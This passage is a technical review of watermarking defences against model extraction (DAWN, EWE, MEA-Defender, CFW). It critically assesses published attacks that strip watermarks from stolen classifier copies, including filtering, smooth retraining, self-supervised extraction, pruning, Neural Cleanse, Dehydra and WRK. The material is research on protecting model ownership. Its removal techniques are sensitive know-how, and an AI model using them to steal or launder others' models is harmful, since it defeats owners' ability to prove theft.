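Szyller and colleagues also tested whether a smaller surrogate could learn the task but lack the capacity to learn the watermark. A three-layer digit classifier with about 62,000 weights learned neither, scoring 11% on the task and 14% on the triggers. With weight decay added, the same network scored 96% on the task and 98% on the triggers. It therefore had enough capacity for both, and its first failure was probably a training problem. That failure is little evidence for their conclusion that shrinking the network ruins the copy along with the watermark.

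### Searching for the false answers

DAWN's mapping function is meant to give near-identical inputs the same code, so that an attacker can't expose false answers by sending slightly altered versions. Szyller and colleagues tested the function separately on 10,000 handwritten digits, 121 of which were triggers, with ten altered versions of each. At least 85% of the altered triggers kept both their code and the victim's real answer at every alteration size except the largest, where 74% did.

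They took this to mean that 85% of the trigger set would stay in the attacker's training data. However, the percentages are shares of queries, and an attacker can drop an image as soon as one of its ten versions gets a different answer. At the second-largest alteration, 180 of the 1,210 trigger queries gave a changed code or class, and these could come from as few as 18 triggers or from all 121. Dropping every image with any such change would remove at most 370 of the attacker's 10,000 images. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the watermark would survive this filtering.

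Another filter, activation clustering, uses a trained surrogate to find false labels. The attacker trains the surrogate on all the data, records the activity of its last hidden layer for each training image, and splits each class's images into two clusters. If the images with false labels share a pattern, they should fall into the smaller cluster, which the attacker then discards.

On average, this found only 67 of 250 triggers and threw away 26% of the correctly labelled data, so it did no better than discarding images at random. DAWN's triggers have no common feature, so their activations are scattered among those of ordinary images. The method was more selective on the five-layer traffic-sign network, where the smaller clusters held 24% of the triggers but only 6% of the data. Discarding those clusters would still have left about three-quarters of the watermark.

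### Discarding part of the data

Since DAWN spreads its false answers evenly over the queries, an attacker who throws away half the data at random also throws away about half the triggers. A surrogate trained on the rest should match about half of the client's trigger set, which is DAWN's usual pass mark. Szyller and colleagues admit that this works, but argue that the attacker must accept a less accurate copy or collect more data.

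A judge can also counter an attacker who discards answers. Suppose the attacker needs 100,000 answers for a good ten-class copy, sends 200,000 queries and discards half of the answers. At DAWN's ratio of 0.109%, the client's trigger set grows from 109 to 218, and the surrogate still learns about 109 false labels. This halves the match rate but leaves the number of matches unchanged. An innocent model with a one-in-ten chance of matching each trigger would match 109 of 218 with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, far below DAWN's limit of 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶.

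If the attacker sent 400,000 queries and kept a quarter of them, the surrogate would match about 109 of 436 triggers. The probability of that happening by chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too high to meet DAWN's limit for a million clients but would still be strong evidence of copying. Discarding data therefore mainly defeats a judge who uses a fixed pass mark of 50%. The judge could instead set the pass mark according to the size of the trigger set.

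### Do attackers lack spare data?

Szyller and colleagues respond to several of these attacks in much the same way, by arguing that relevant data are the attacker's scarcest resource. An attacker who needs every image for training can't discard any or set some aside as a labelled test set, which regularisation seems to require. In the digit experiments with dropout, the surrogate's accuracy jumped between about 10% and 50% during training while its training loss stayed low, so the attacker would need test images to know when to stop.

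For common image tasks, the first part of this argument is weak. Szyller and colleagues left more than a million ImageNet images unused in their own Knockoff Nets attack, and the $30 copy of a commercial service in 2018 suggests that extra queries can be cheap. The argument is much stronger for medical scans and other private data, where an attacker may have few relevant images.

A labelled test set is easier to get, because the API can supply the labels. At a watermark ratio of 0.5%, false answers would change the measured agreement with the victim by at most half a percentage point. If the surrogate agrees with the victim on 77% of inputs, a test set of 1,000 images estimates that rate with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The attacker can't measure the watermark success rate, because the triggers are secret, so an attacker who chooses the most accurate surrogate can't tell whether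 the watermark is gone.

Szyller and colleagues concede in an appendix that DAWN offers no protection when the attacker has unlimited natural data. Their evidence comes from attacks on surrogate models that had already been trained.

### Eleven schemes under common conditions

Watermark designers usually choose the attacks they test against. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) instead tested eleven published schemes against a shared collection of 29 removal methods, gathered from the literature and their own work, in *SoK*. Some of these methods alter a finished model or its inputs, and the rest train a new model on the victim's answers. The schemes included DAWN, EWE, the wrong-label triggers of Adi and colleagues and the white-square triggers of Zhang and colleagues. Three of the others store a message in the network's weights or internal activity.

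For the attacks that train a new model, the attacker had the victim's training images without their labels. The victims were a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it met two conditions:

- The surrogate was at most five percentage points less accurate than the victim.
- Its watermark success rate fell below a threshold that unmarked models would exceed only 5% of the time.

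Lukas and colleagues set the thresholds by running 100 random trigger sets on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. DAWN's threshold was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet, and EWE's was 5% and 16%. These thresholds are low, so a DAWN mark that passes at 16% may still fall well short of the 50% that DAWN's judge normally requires, and a mark that fails leaves the owner with almost no evidence.

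The owner and the attacker could each choose from several settings. The results assume the owner picks the best setting given the attacker's best response, so a poorly tuned watermark shouldn't explain the failures. The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10, then ImageNet.

| How the attacker trained the surrogate | Wrong-label triggers | DAWN | EWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, from scratch | lost / lost | kept / lost | kept / kept |
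| Different architecture, from scratch | lost / lost | kept / lost | lost / kept |
| Starting from a network trained on another task | lost / lost | kept / lost | lost / lost |
| Averaged answers to altered images | not tested | lost / lost | not tested |
| Queries with unrelated images | kept / kept | not tested | kept / kept |

On ImageNet, DAWN's mark failed even when the attacker simply trained a new network on all the answers. *SoK* does not explain why. One possible reason is that a ResNet-50 trained on more than a million images is less likely to memorise each exception than a large network trained on 50,000 small images. DAWN's own high success rates came from sets of at most 160,000 queries, so they may not apply to a copy made with ImageNet's full training set.

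The last row partly supports the argument that attackers lack data. Queries with unrelated images left almost all the watermarks in place on CIFAR-10 and didn't produce an accurate surrogate on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues concluded that a removal attack needs images from the victim's own task. On CIFAR-10, about 5,000 images were enough when the surrogate started from a pretrained network, compared with about 20,000 when it was trained from scratch. ImageNet took at least 500,000 either way.

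### Averaging the answers to altered images

Lukas and colleagues designed one attack, smooth retraining, specifically for DAWN. The attacker sends several versions of each photograph, such as cropped or flipped ones, and trains the surrogate on the average of the answers.

Suppose DAWN treats five versions of a truck photograph as unrelated inputs. If it returns "bus" for one and "truck" for the other four, the average label is 80% truck, and a surrogate trained on that average is unlikely to memorise "bus". At a watermark ratio of 0.5%, three or more of the five labels would be false for only about one photograph in 800,000.

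If the mapping function gave all five versions the same code, DAWN would return "bus" every time and averaging wouldn't help the attacker. Szyller and colleagues had only tested the function with small perturbations of digits. They expected it to cope with rotated, shifted and recoloured images too, because it uses the victim's internal features, which should change little when the victim's prediction stays the same.

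Smooth retraining removed the watermark on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it was the only attack that did. It multiplies the number of queries, which raises the price and may draw attention. Its averaging also works less well against Neural Honeytrace, which gives similar images similar answers.

### Starting from another network

EWE's watermark survived on both datasets when the attacker trained the same architecture from scratch, but failed on both when the surrogate started from a network trained for another task. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the watermark is in the simple features that a network's early layers detect. A pretrained network already has such features, so it doesn't need to learn them from the victim.

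They didn't test that explanation, and it fits poorly with a 2020 result from Jia and colleagues, in which entangling only the last layers seemed to be enough. Whatever the cause, the result matters because starting from a pretrained network is normal practice, and the surrogates in the Knockoff Nets attack also started from one.

On ImageNet, the attacker lost about three points of accuracy by removing EWE's mark and at most two by removing any other scheme's. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could remove any of the marks and lose less than one point. Adapting a pretrained network to ImageNet took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10 at the prices of the time, compared with $43 for training from scratch.

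No single attack removed every mark on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues also state that starting from a pretrained network removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results show that DAWN survived. Combining a pretrained network with label smoothing removed all eleven marks on both datasets. Label smoothing mixes each answer with an even spread over all classes, so training never pushes the surrogate to be fully certain of any label, true or false.

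The study concluded that none of the eleven schemes was robust. It predates the margin-based watermark, MAT, MEA-Defender and the other later designs, so it can't show whether those would have done better.

### Learning features without the victim's answers

DAWN's designers assumed that the attacker has no expectations about the answers and treats each one as true. An attacker who can group similar images without labels doesn't have to trust every answer. Luan, Tan and colleagues presented an attack based on this idea in *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (February 2026).

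Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. The method that they mainly used, SimCLR, makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different images apart. Its loss for two versions i and j of the same image is

−log( exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ), summed over every other image k in the batch

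Here z is an image's features, sim measures the similarity of two sets of features, and τ is a temperature. The formula contains no class labels, so the victim's answers can't influence the features, whether those answers are false or just carry a watermark trained into the victim's model.

The attacker then picks images whose features lie far apart, sends them to the API and uses the answers to label regions of the feature space with classes. In the simplest version, the attacker keeps the features fixed and trains only a final linear layer on the API's answers.

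With fixed features, the surrogate gets a lower loss by ignoring a false label on one of many similar images than by fitting it. Suppose 200 truck photographs have nearly the same features and the API labels one of them "bus". If the surrogate gives all 200 a 99.5% probability of being a truck, its total loss is about 6.3, mostly from the false label. To give that one photograph a 50% probability of being a bus, it would have to do the same for the other 199, which would raise the loss to about 139. A network that learns its own features can avoid this increase by giving the mislabeled photograph unusual features.

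Trained-in marks such as EWE and MAT have a related problem. They are meant to pass into a surrogate because it learns features like the victim's from the victim's answers. A surrogate that gets its features elsewhere is much less likely to pick up the mark this way. Luan and colleagues instead attribute their results to triggers becoming outliers in the feature space, which makes them easy to avoid. For trained-in marks, that can't be the main reason, since attackers rarely query the triggers in the first place.

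### How much of the mark remained in 2026

Luan and colleagues assumed that the API returns only hard labels and that the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. The attacker has either a few images from the victim's task or a larger collection of other images. The researchers tested four trained-in schemes, using ResNet-50 networks. The table compares their attack with ordinary extraction, and its last three columns give the share of triggers each model matched.

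| Dataset and scheme | Victim's accuracy | New attack's accuracy | Unmarked models | Ordinary extraction | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, margin-based | 88% | 88% | 0.6% | 58% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, MAT | 88% | 84% | 45% | 56% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, EWE | 86% | 89% | 0.5% | 36% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, MEA-Defender | 86% | 87% | 1% | 45% | 2% |
| ImageNet, margin-based | 70% | 68% | 5% | 31% | 5% |
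| ImageNet, MAT | 74% | 71% | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| ImageNet, EWE | 74% | 71% | 3% | 38% | 4% |
| ImageNet, MEA-Defender | 70% | 70% | 4% | 36% | 6% |

In most rows, the surrogate matched about as many triggers as unmarked models did. For MAT, the surrogate matched 44% and independent models matched 45%, which supports the concern that MAT's triggers are images that many models get wrong in the same way. A trace of the margin-based and EWE marks may remain on CIFAR-10. Luan and colleagues count a mark as removed at 30% or less, but EWE's 5.5% is slightly above the 5% threshold that Lukas and colleagues set for it. EWE's result on CIFAR-10 is less informative than the others because the victim matched only 27% of the triggers.

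In these tests, the attacker queried the entire training set. For ImageNet, that is about 1.2 million images, far more than the attack's stated budget of 500 to 30,000 queries. The ImageNet surrogates started from features learned on CIFAR-10's small images. The attacker then retrained the whole network on the victim's predictions, so fixed features can't explain why the watermark disappeared on ImageNet.

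The evidence for self-supervised features is clearer on CIFAR-10. When Luan and colleagues left out the self-supervised step, accuracy dropped and more of the watermark transferred to the surrogate. Changing how the attacker chose queries affected accuracy but left the watermark success rate at about 8%. They also paired five victim architectures with five surrogate architectures, and the margin-based watermark's success rate stayed between 5% and 7% in every pairing.

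They did not test Neural Honeytrace, DeepTracer or T2S. T2S trains its victim against a practice surrogate that learns from the victim's answers, so the victim is not trained to withstand an attacker whose features come from elsewhere.

### Fewer queries, fewer triggers

The number of queries the attack needs depends heavily on which unlabelled images the attacker has. The next table gives accuracy and watermark success rate for surrogates of a marked CIFAR-10 model. STL-10 is another small public image set.

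| Images used to learn the features | 500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83% / 3% | 85% / 4% |
| ImageNet | 67% / 6% | 78% / 7% |
| STL-10 | 65% / 8% | 74% / 11% |

With images from the victim's own task, 500 answers were nearly enough. (The study's text reports the same accuracy with 100 queries, but the figure in its detailed results is 500.) The images don't have to cover every class. When Luan and colleagues removed five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the unlabelled data, the surrogate of a margin-based model still reached 83% accuracy and matched 7% of the triggers.

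The attacker still needs many relevant images for the best results, but can learn from most of them without sending them to the API. At DAWN's ratio of 0.109% for a ten-class model, an attacker who sends 500 queries has about a one-in-two chance of getting any false answers, and usually gets just one. To place 109 triggers among 500 queries, the owner would have to falsify 22% of all answers.

Luan and colleagues tested DAWN and report that the surrogates matched 12% to 15% of the triggers after 500 to 5,000 queries, with accuracies of 72% to 83%. But they also list a watermark success rate of 99% for the victim model, even though DAWN doesn't watermark that model. They may have trained the false labels into the victim or measured the API's altered answers instead of the model's own. The calculation from the number of queries is better evidence against DAWN than this test.

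## Can the watermark be removed from a finished copy?

A thief whose surrogate has learned the watermark can still try to remove it. Because the thief has the model file, they can inspect the network, delete parts of it or train it further. But they don't know which inputs are triggers, so they can't easily tell whether an attempt has worked.

The DAWN and EWE papers both test whether their own watermarks can be removed from a finished copy. DAWN's watermark was easy to remove when the attacker had many images. EWE's survived the standard removal methods of 2020, but later attacks removed it with little loss of accuracy.

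### Copying the copy

In the DAWN paper (2019, revised in 2021), Szyller and colleagues let the attacker run a second extraction against the first surrogate. The first surrogate has no DAWN layer in front of it, and it learned each false label as an exception for a single image. When the attacker sends it different images, it mostly answers as an unmarked model would, so the second surrogate has no false labels to memorise. In a variant, the attacker fine-tunes the first surrogate on these answers instead of training a new model.

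Attackers with plenty of data used Knockoff Nets, with a fresh set of 100,000 ImageNet images for each step. Attackers with little data used PRADA and had to divide their natural images between the two steps, which left five images per class for digits and traffic signs and 500 per class for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy, then watermark success rate. The marked surrogates in the second column come from a single extraction, for which the PRADA attacker could use all the natural images.

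| Victim and attack | Marked surrogate | Second extraction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five layers (PRADA) | 79% / 100% | 49% / 11% | 64% / 22% |
| Traffic signs, five layers (PRADA) | 61% / 98% | 30% / 3% | 42% / 9% |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers (PRADA) | 61% / 71% | 38% / 3% | 38% / 4% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 (Knockoff Nets) | 98% / 100% | 97% / 18% | 97% / 8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 (Knockoff Nets) | 88% / 100% | 85% / 12% | 85% / 17% |
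| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 (Knockoff Nets) | 72% / 94% | 71% / 10% | 71% / 23% |

When the attacker had plenty of images, removing the watermark lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by less than four percentage points. Szyller and colleagues say the second step increases the accuracy loss by 20% to 80%, but for the traffic-sign ResNet that increase is at most half a percentage point.

With few images, the attacker had to choose between a marked copy and a much less accurate unmarked one. On CIFAR-10, the marked copy was 61% accurate and the unmarked one 38%. Most of that gap came from splitting the images, because the first surrogate, trained on half of them, was only 46% accurate before any removal. Even the marked copy was far less accurate than the victim, which reached 85%, so here the difficulty of extraction protected the owner at least as much as the watermark did.

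A watermark may provide some evidence even when its match rate falls below DAWN's usual 50% threshold. The fine-tuned ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 still matched 17% of the triggers. If innocent models match 10% of triggers, one would match at least 17 out of 100 about 2% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence. If they match only 1%, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, but innocent models may match more often on the unrelated photographs used here.

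Szyller and colleagues also tested pruning, setting randomly chosen weights to zero. They concluded that it ruins the model before it removes the mark. Their results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 are consistent with this. With half of its weights zeroed, the model was 86% accurate and still matched 81% of the triggers. With three-quarters zeroed, its accuracy fell to 37% and it matched 8% of the triggers.

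The traffic-sign ResNet-34 is an exception. Removing half of its weights cut the watermark success rate from 73% to 33%, which is below the usual pass mark, while accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.4%. (The paper gives two success rates for this surrogate, and the pruning results start from the lower one.)

### Why pruning left EWE's mark in place

EWE's training loss makes the model use the same features for triggers and ordinary images. Jia and colleagues argued in 2020 that an attacker who removes such a watermark must also damage the model's performance. In their tests, the attacker knew the victim model's architecture and had its training images, but not the labels.

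The attacker first extracted a surrogate and then removed the neurons that ordinary images activated least. EWE's triggers rely on neurons that ordinary images also activate, so those neurons remained. On both datasets tested, reducing the watermark success rate below 20% lowered the surrogate's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

Fine-pruning adds a round of training after pruning, which lets the network recover some accuracy and may overwrite the watermark. It gave the attacker a better trade-off than pruning alone, but the watermark's success rate stayed around 20% until further pruning began to hurt accuracy. That rate is still enough to claim ownership under Jia and colleagues' t-test. The extra training used the watermarked victim model's answers, which carry information about the watermark even for ordinary images.

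Neural Cleanse instead tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from other classes to that class. A class that needs an unusually small change is probably a backdoor's target, and the attacker can then retrain the model to ignore the change. Neural Cleanse reports an anomaly index and treats values above 2 as suspicious. On Fashion MNIST, an ordinary watermark scored 8.84 on average, while EWE scored 1.24 and escaped detection.

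EWE avoids detection partly because its triggers come from one source class, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on images from every other class. The owner can also make the trigger large or take it from another dataset, so the change doesn't have to be small.

The mark also survived when the attacker adapted a surrogate from one set of traffic signs to another. Retraining only the final layers achieved up to 98.25% accuracy on the new signs and left the mark intact. Retraining every layer weakened the mark, but the network lost what it had learned from the original signs before it lost the mark.

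### Guessing the right pair of classes

An attacker can also reverse EWE's training. Jia and colleagues told one attacker everything about the watermark except its source and target classes. The attacker guessed a pair, built triggers for it, and extracted the victim model while pushing those triggers away from the target class. This attack happens during extraction, before the copy is finished, but it directly tests whether entanglement can be undone.

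| Dataset | No disentangling | Wrong pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| MNIST | 42% | 30% | 0.08% |

On Speech Commands, the results varied widely, and the attack lowered the watermark success rate to 17% on average.

Guessing the right pair of classes removed nearly all of the watermark, but a wrong guess left enough to support a claim. Jia and colleagues point out that a ten-class model has 90 possible pairs, and that training a surrogate for each would defeat the purpose of stealing the model. For small networks, however, training that many surrogates takes only modest compute. An attacker who knew the trigger could also narrow down the pair by stamping it on a few images and checking the victim's answers. EWE's protection against this attack therefore depends mainly on keeping the trigger secret.

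### Recovering the mark from the model itself

In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) removed watermarks without knowing which scheme the owner had used. They presented the attack, Dehydra, at a security conference in October 2024. A marked network has memorised its triggers, so its weights must contain traces of them, and Dehydra relies on those traces.

Dehydra uses model inversion to generate images that the network strongly associates with a given class. For the class that the owner assigned to the triggers, these images contain traces of the triggers as well as features of the class's real members. Dehydra then trains the network to unlearn these images.

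Unlearning all the recovered images would also reduce the network's accuracy on the real class. Lu and colleagues found that when all triggers share one target class, the network's loss changes more smoothly around that class than around others. Dehydra uses this difference to find the target class and limit the unlearning to it. It also sorts the recovered images into those that resemble triggers and those that resemble ordinary members of the class, and uses the second group to preserve accuracy.

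The Dehydra paper reports that the attack removed all ten watermarks tested, on three datasets. The attacker had less than 2% of the training data and, for five of the schemes, needed none. The models kept at least 90% of their original performance. A model with 94% accuracy could drop to 85% and still meet that standard, whereas Lukas and colleagues allowed a loss of only five points.

*MarkErase* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) specifically targets entangled watermarks. It reports that a model with such a watermark tends to assign altered inputs to the watermark's target class, as Zhu and colleagues had found for EWE.

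The MarkErase attack detects the watermark early on from patterns in the watermarked model's classifications. It then trains the copy by selective distillation, which is meant to transfer the task without the watermark. The attacker needs only a small set of clean images. Fei and colleagues report a watermark success rate close to zero with minimal loss of accuracy.

Both attacks exploit the link between the triggers and the target class. Entanglement strengthens that link to help the watermark survive copying, but this may also make the target class easier to find.

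### Attacking the boundary around ordinary images

Xiao and colleagues developed the Watermark Removal attacK (WRK) because they thought earlier attacks gave a false impression of how well entangled watermarks resist removal. Their study appeared in 2025, and they published it at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

A proof for a simple type of network gives a theoretical reason why entanglement hinders many removal methods. In such a network, a higher entanglement score forces a stronger link between how the weights affect triggers and how they affect ordinary images. A change that weakens the watermark is then likely to disturb the model's performance on its task as well. The proof gives a lower limit on this link, but the inference that the link makes the watermark harder to remove rests on earlier experiments.

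WRK works because the owner usually makes a trigger by altering an ordinary image and changing its label. Suppose the marked model is meant to classify a truck with a small square in the corner as "frog". It must still classify the plain truck as "truck", so its output has to change somewhere between the two images. The watermark depends on that decision boundary, even if the features on either side are thoroughly mixed.

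The attacker doesn't know about the square, so WRK makes large changes to ordinary images, gives the altered images random labels, and trains the surrogate on them together with correctly labelled ordinary images. Where the altered images resemble the triggers, the model learns that no class is more likely than another. In a ten-class task, it should label a trigger "frog" about one time in ten. The correctly labelled images keep the model accurate on its task.

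Pruning depends on finding neurons that serve only the watermark, and entanglement leaves few of them. Trigger inversion depends on reconstructing a pattern that may be large, complicated or different for every image. WRK disturbs the whole area in which a trigger is likely to lie, so it doesn't depend on finding those neurons or reconstructing the trigger.

Ordinary adversarial training also uses altered images, but it makes smaller changes and keeps the correct labels, so it moves the decision boundary less. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, adversarial training left 81% of MEA-Defender's mark in a CIFAR-10 model.

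WRK also replaces the network's final layer and discourages the new weights from returning to their old values, as in an earlier method called feature shift tuning (FST). The next table uses watermark success rates to show what each part contributed when Xiao and colleagues attacked the marked victim models directly. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the original throughout.

| Marked model | Before | Altered images only | New final layer only | Full WRK |
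|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 12% | 24% | 9% |
| MEA-Defender, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 72% | 7% | 8% |
| EWE, ImageNette | 99.9% | 19% | 69% | 11% |
| MEA-Defender, ImageNette | 80% | 51% | 37% | 4% |

The boundary explanation fits EWE well, but it doesn't explain the result for MEA-Defender on CIFAR-10, where replacing the final layer accounted for the entire effect. MEA-Defender's triggers combine parts of two images, so altering a single ordinary image may not produce anything close to them.

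### Does removal have to ruin the model?

The most relevant test for an API owner is extraction followed by removal. Xiao and colleagues extracted CIFAR-10 models with 25,000 queries, then gave the attacker 5% of the training set, or 2,500 correctly labelled images, for the removal step. The victim and surrogate were both ResNet-18 models. The table lists the surrogate's accuracy, then its watermark success rate, for WRK and some of the earlier methods.

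| Removal method | EWE | MEA-Defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% / 99.7% | 82.2% / 99.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.0% / 96.7% | 82.1% / 75.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 87.8% / 81.7% | 83.1% / 62.1% |
| BTI-DBF, a newer form of trigger inversion | 87.1% / 10.2% | 80.2% / 20.4% |
| SEAM, which makes the model forget and relearn | 88.6% / 10.2% | 80.2% / 35.5% |
| FST | 87.3% / 5.3% | 79.8% / 5.2% |
| WRK | 88.5% / 5.9% | 81.4% / 4.8% |

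WRK lowered the success rate of EWE's watermark from almost perfect to below the 17.5% rate for unmarked models, and the surrogate lost 0.6 points of accuracy. At least for this version of EWE, this contradicts the claim that removing an entangled watermark must ruin the model. A network can keep the features that triggers and ordinary images share while its later layers learn to use them differently.

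The results also weaken Xiao and colleagues' own claim that earlier removal methods fail against entangled marks. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning did fail, but on the surrogates FST removed EWE's and MEA-Defender's marks about as well as WRK did, though WRK reduced accuracy less. On the original EWE model, WRK removed clearly more of the mark than FST, which left 24% of it.

WRK left MEA-Defender's watermark at 7.6%, above the 1.0% rate for unmarked models, although Xiao and colleagues state that WRK pushed every watermark in the victim models below the unmarked rate. An owner with many triggers could detect this difference. However, WRK's random labels might also raise the rate for an unmarked model, so the remaining matches may not come from the watermark.

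A real attacker would also find it harder to choose the right settings. When Xiao and colleagues varied two of WRK's settings, EWE's success rate in the victim model ranged from 1% to 91%, although most combinations removed the mark. For MEA-Defender, it ranged from 8% to 82%. Some settings that removed the mark gave nearly the same accuracy as some that didn't, so an attacker without the triggers might keep a surrogate that still carried the mark.

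The tests provide little evidence on whether margin-based marks can be removed from copies. The margin-based version tested used only ten triggers, and the surrogates matched 10% of them before any removal attempt, the same rate as unmarked models. The study also didn't test DeepTracer or T2S.

### A watermark made from a whole class

Xiao and colleagues responded to WRK with their own scheme, the class-feature watermark (CFW). The owner collects images from several classes unrelated to the task and gives them all the same label. For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used 150 images from ten unrelated classes of CIFAR-100. If the chosen label is "airplane", the model might learn to classify chairs, flowers and bottles as airplanes.

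A marked model puts such images in one artificial class, even though they share no pattern that an attacker could reconstruct. An ordinary model should spread them over many labels.

CFW also leaves less boundary for WRK to attack. With EWE, the plain truck is an ordinary image close to the trigger but with a different label. A chair in CFW has no such counterpart in the task. However many trucks and frogs the attacker alters, they are unlikely to land among the chairs and flowers. The artificial class still has to border other classes somewhere, so an attack on that border remains possible in principle.

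CFW needs two additions to its training to survive copying. The first raises the entanglement score, so that more of the mark reaches the surrogate. The second keeps the watermark images together after the surrogate has learned slightly different features. It minimises

L = (1/N²) Σ |(f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ)) · V|

N is the number of watermark images, the sum runs over all pairs of them, and f gives an image's features just before the final layer. V holds the main directions in which the features of ordinary images vary. Xiao and colleagues argue that copying and removal mostly distort the features along these directions.

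Suppose copying stretches the first of two features and leaves the second unchanged. Two watermark images that differ by 3 in the first feature will move farther apart, while two that differ by 3 only in the second will stay the same distance apart. The extra loss therefore reduces differences in the first feature and need not reduce those in the second.

Keeping the images together also changes how the owner tests for the mark. In an experiment with one version of CFW, WRK cut the share of watermark images that received the chosen label from 100% to 20%. But the images' features still formed a tight group, and many of the images had moved to the same new label. Xiao and colleagues therefore count both the chosen label and the label they expect the images to move to.

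A match is easier to get when two labels count, especially if the owner can pick the second label after seeing the suspect's answers. Xiao and colleagues could usually predict the second label from the marked model's features, so an owner could record both labels before any dispute, and a judge should require this.

### CFW after copying and removal

Xiao and colleagues tested CFW on three image tasks, one text task and one audio task, using two extraction attacks. The table shows the attack whose copies kept less of the mark. Each pair gives accuracy, followed by the share of watermark inputs that received either of the two labels. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes grouped into 20, and DBPedia contains short encyclopedia texts.

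| Dataset | Unmarked model's share | Copy | Copy after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12% | 86% / 88% | 87% / 75% |
| CIFAR-20 | 7% | 71% / 81% | 72% / 65% |
| ImageNette | 11% | 85% / 83% | 84% / 73% |
| DBPedia | 15% | 91% / 94% | 92% / 81% |
| Speech Commands | 9% | 96% / 94% | 95% / 79% |

The study's summary claims a match rate of at least 70.15% after extraction and WRK, but the CIFAR-20 copy fell to 64.67%, which is still far above the 7% for an unmarked model. When only the original label counts as a match, the copies' rates after WRK were between 56% and 73%.

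The other schemes did much worse on the two-label measure. After WRK, copies of EWE, MEA-Defender and Blend models gave one of the two labels to 16–22% of the triggers. Random guessing among ten classes would do so for 20% of them.

CFW reduced the victim's accuracy by less than half a point on four of the tasks and by 2.7 points on ImageNette. Xiao and colleagues swapped the victim and surrogate architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that this had little effect on the watermark.

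A thief might also leave CFW in place and add a second watermark to cast doubt on who owns the model. In CIFAR-10 copies altered this way, the original watermark still scored at least 93%, while the added one scored between 32% and 58%. A dated record of the original would show which came first. A thief would also struggle to recognise and block the owner's test queries. The best anomaly detector tested scored 0.66 at picking them out, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

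WRK is an easy test for CFW because it targets altered images that CFW doesn't use. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF weakened CFW more on CIFAR-10 copies, lowering the two-label share from 94% to 73%, while WRK lowered it to 79%. Like WRK, they were designed for trigger-based marks. An attacker who knows about CFW and looks for an artificial class would be a harder test.

All of these results come from CFW's designers. Luan and colleagues did not test CFW, but their self-supervised attack could seriously threaten it, because CFW also relies on the surrogate model learning features similar to the victim's.
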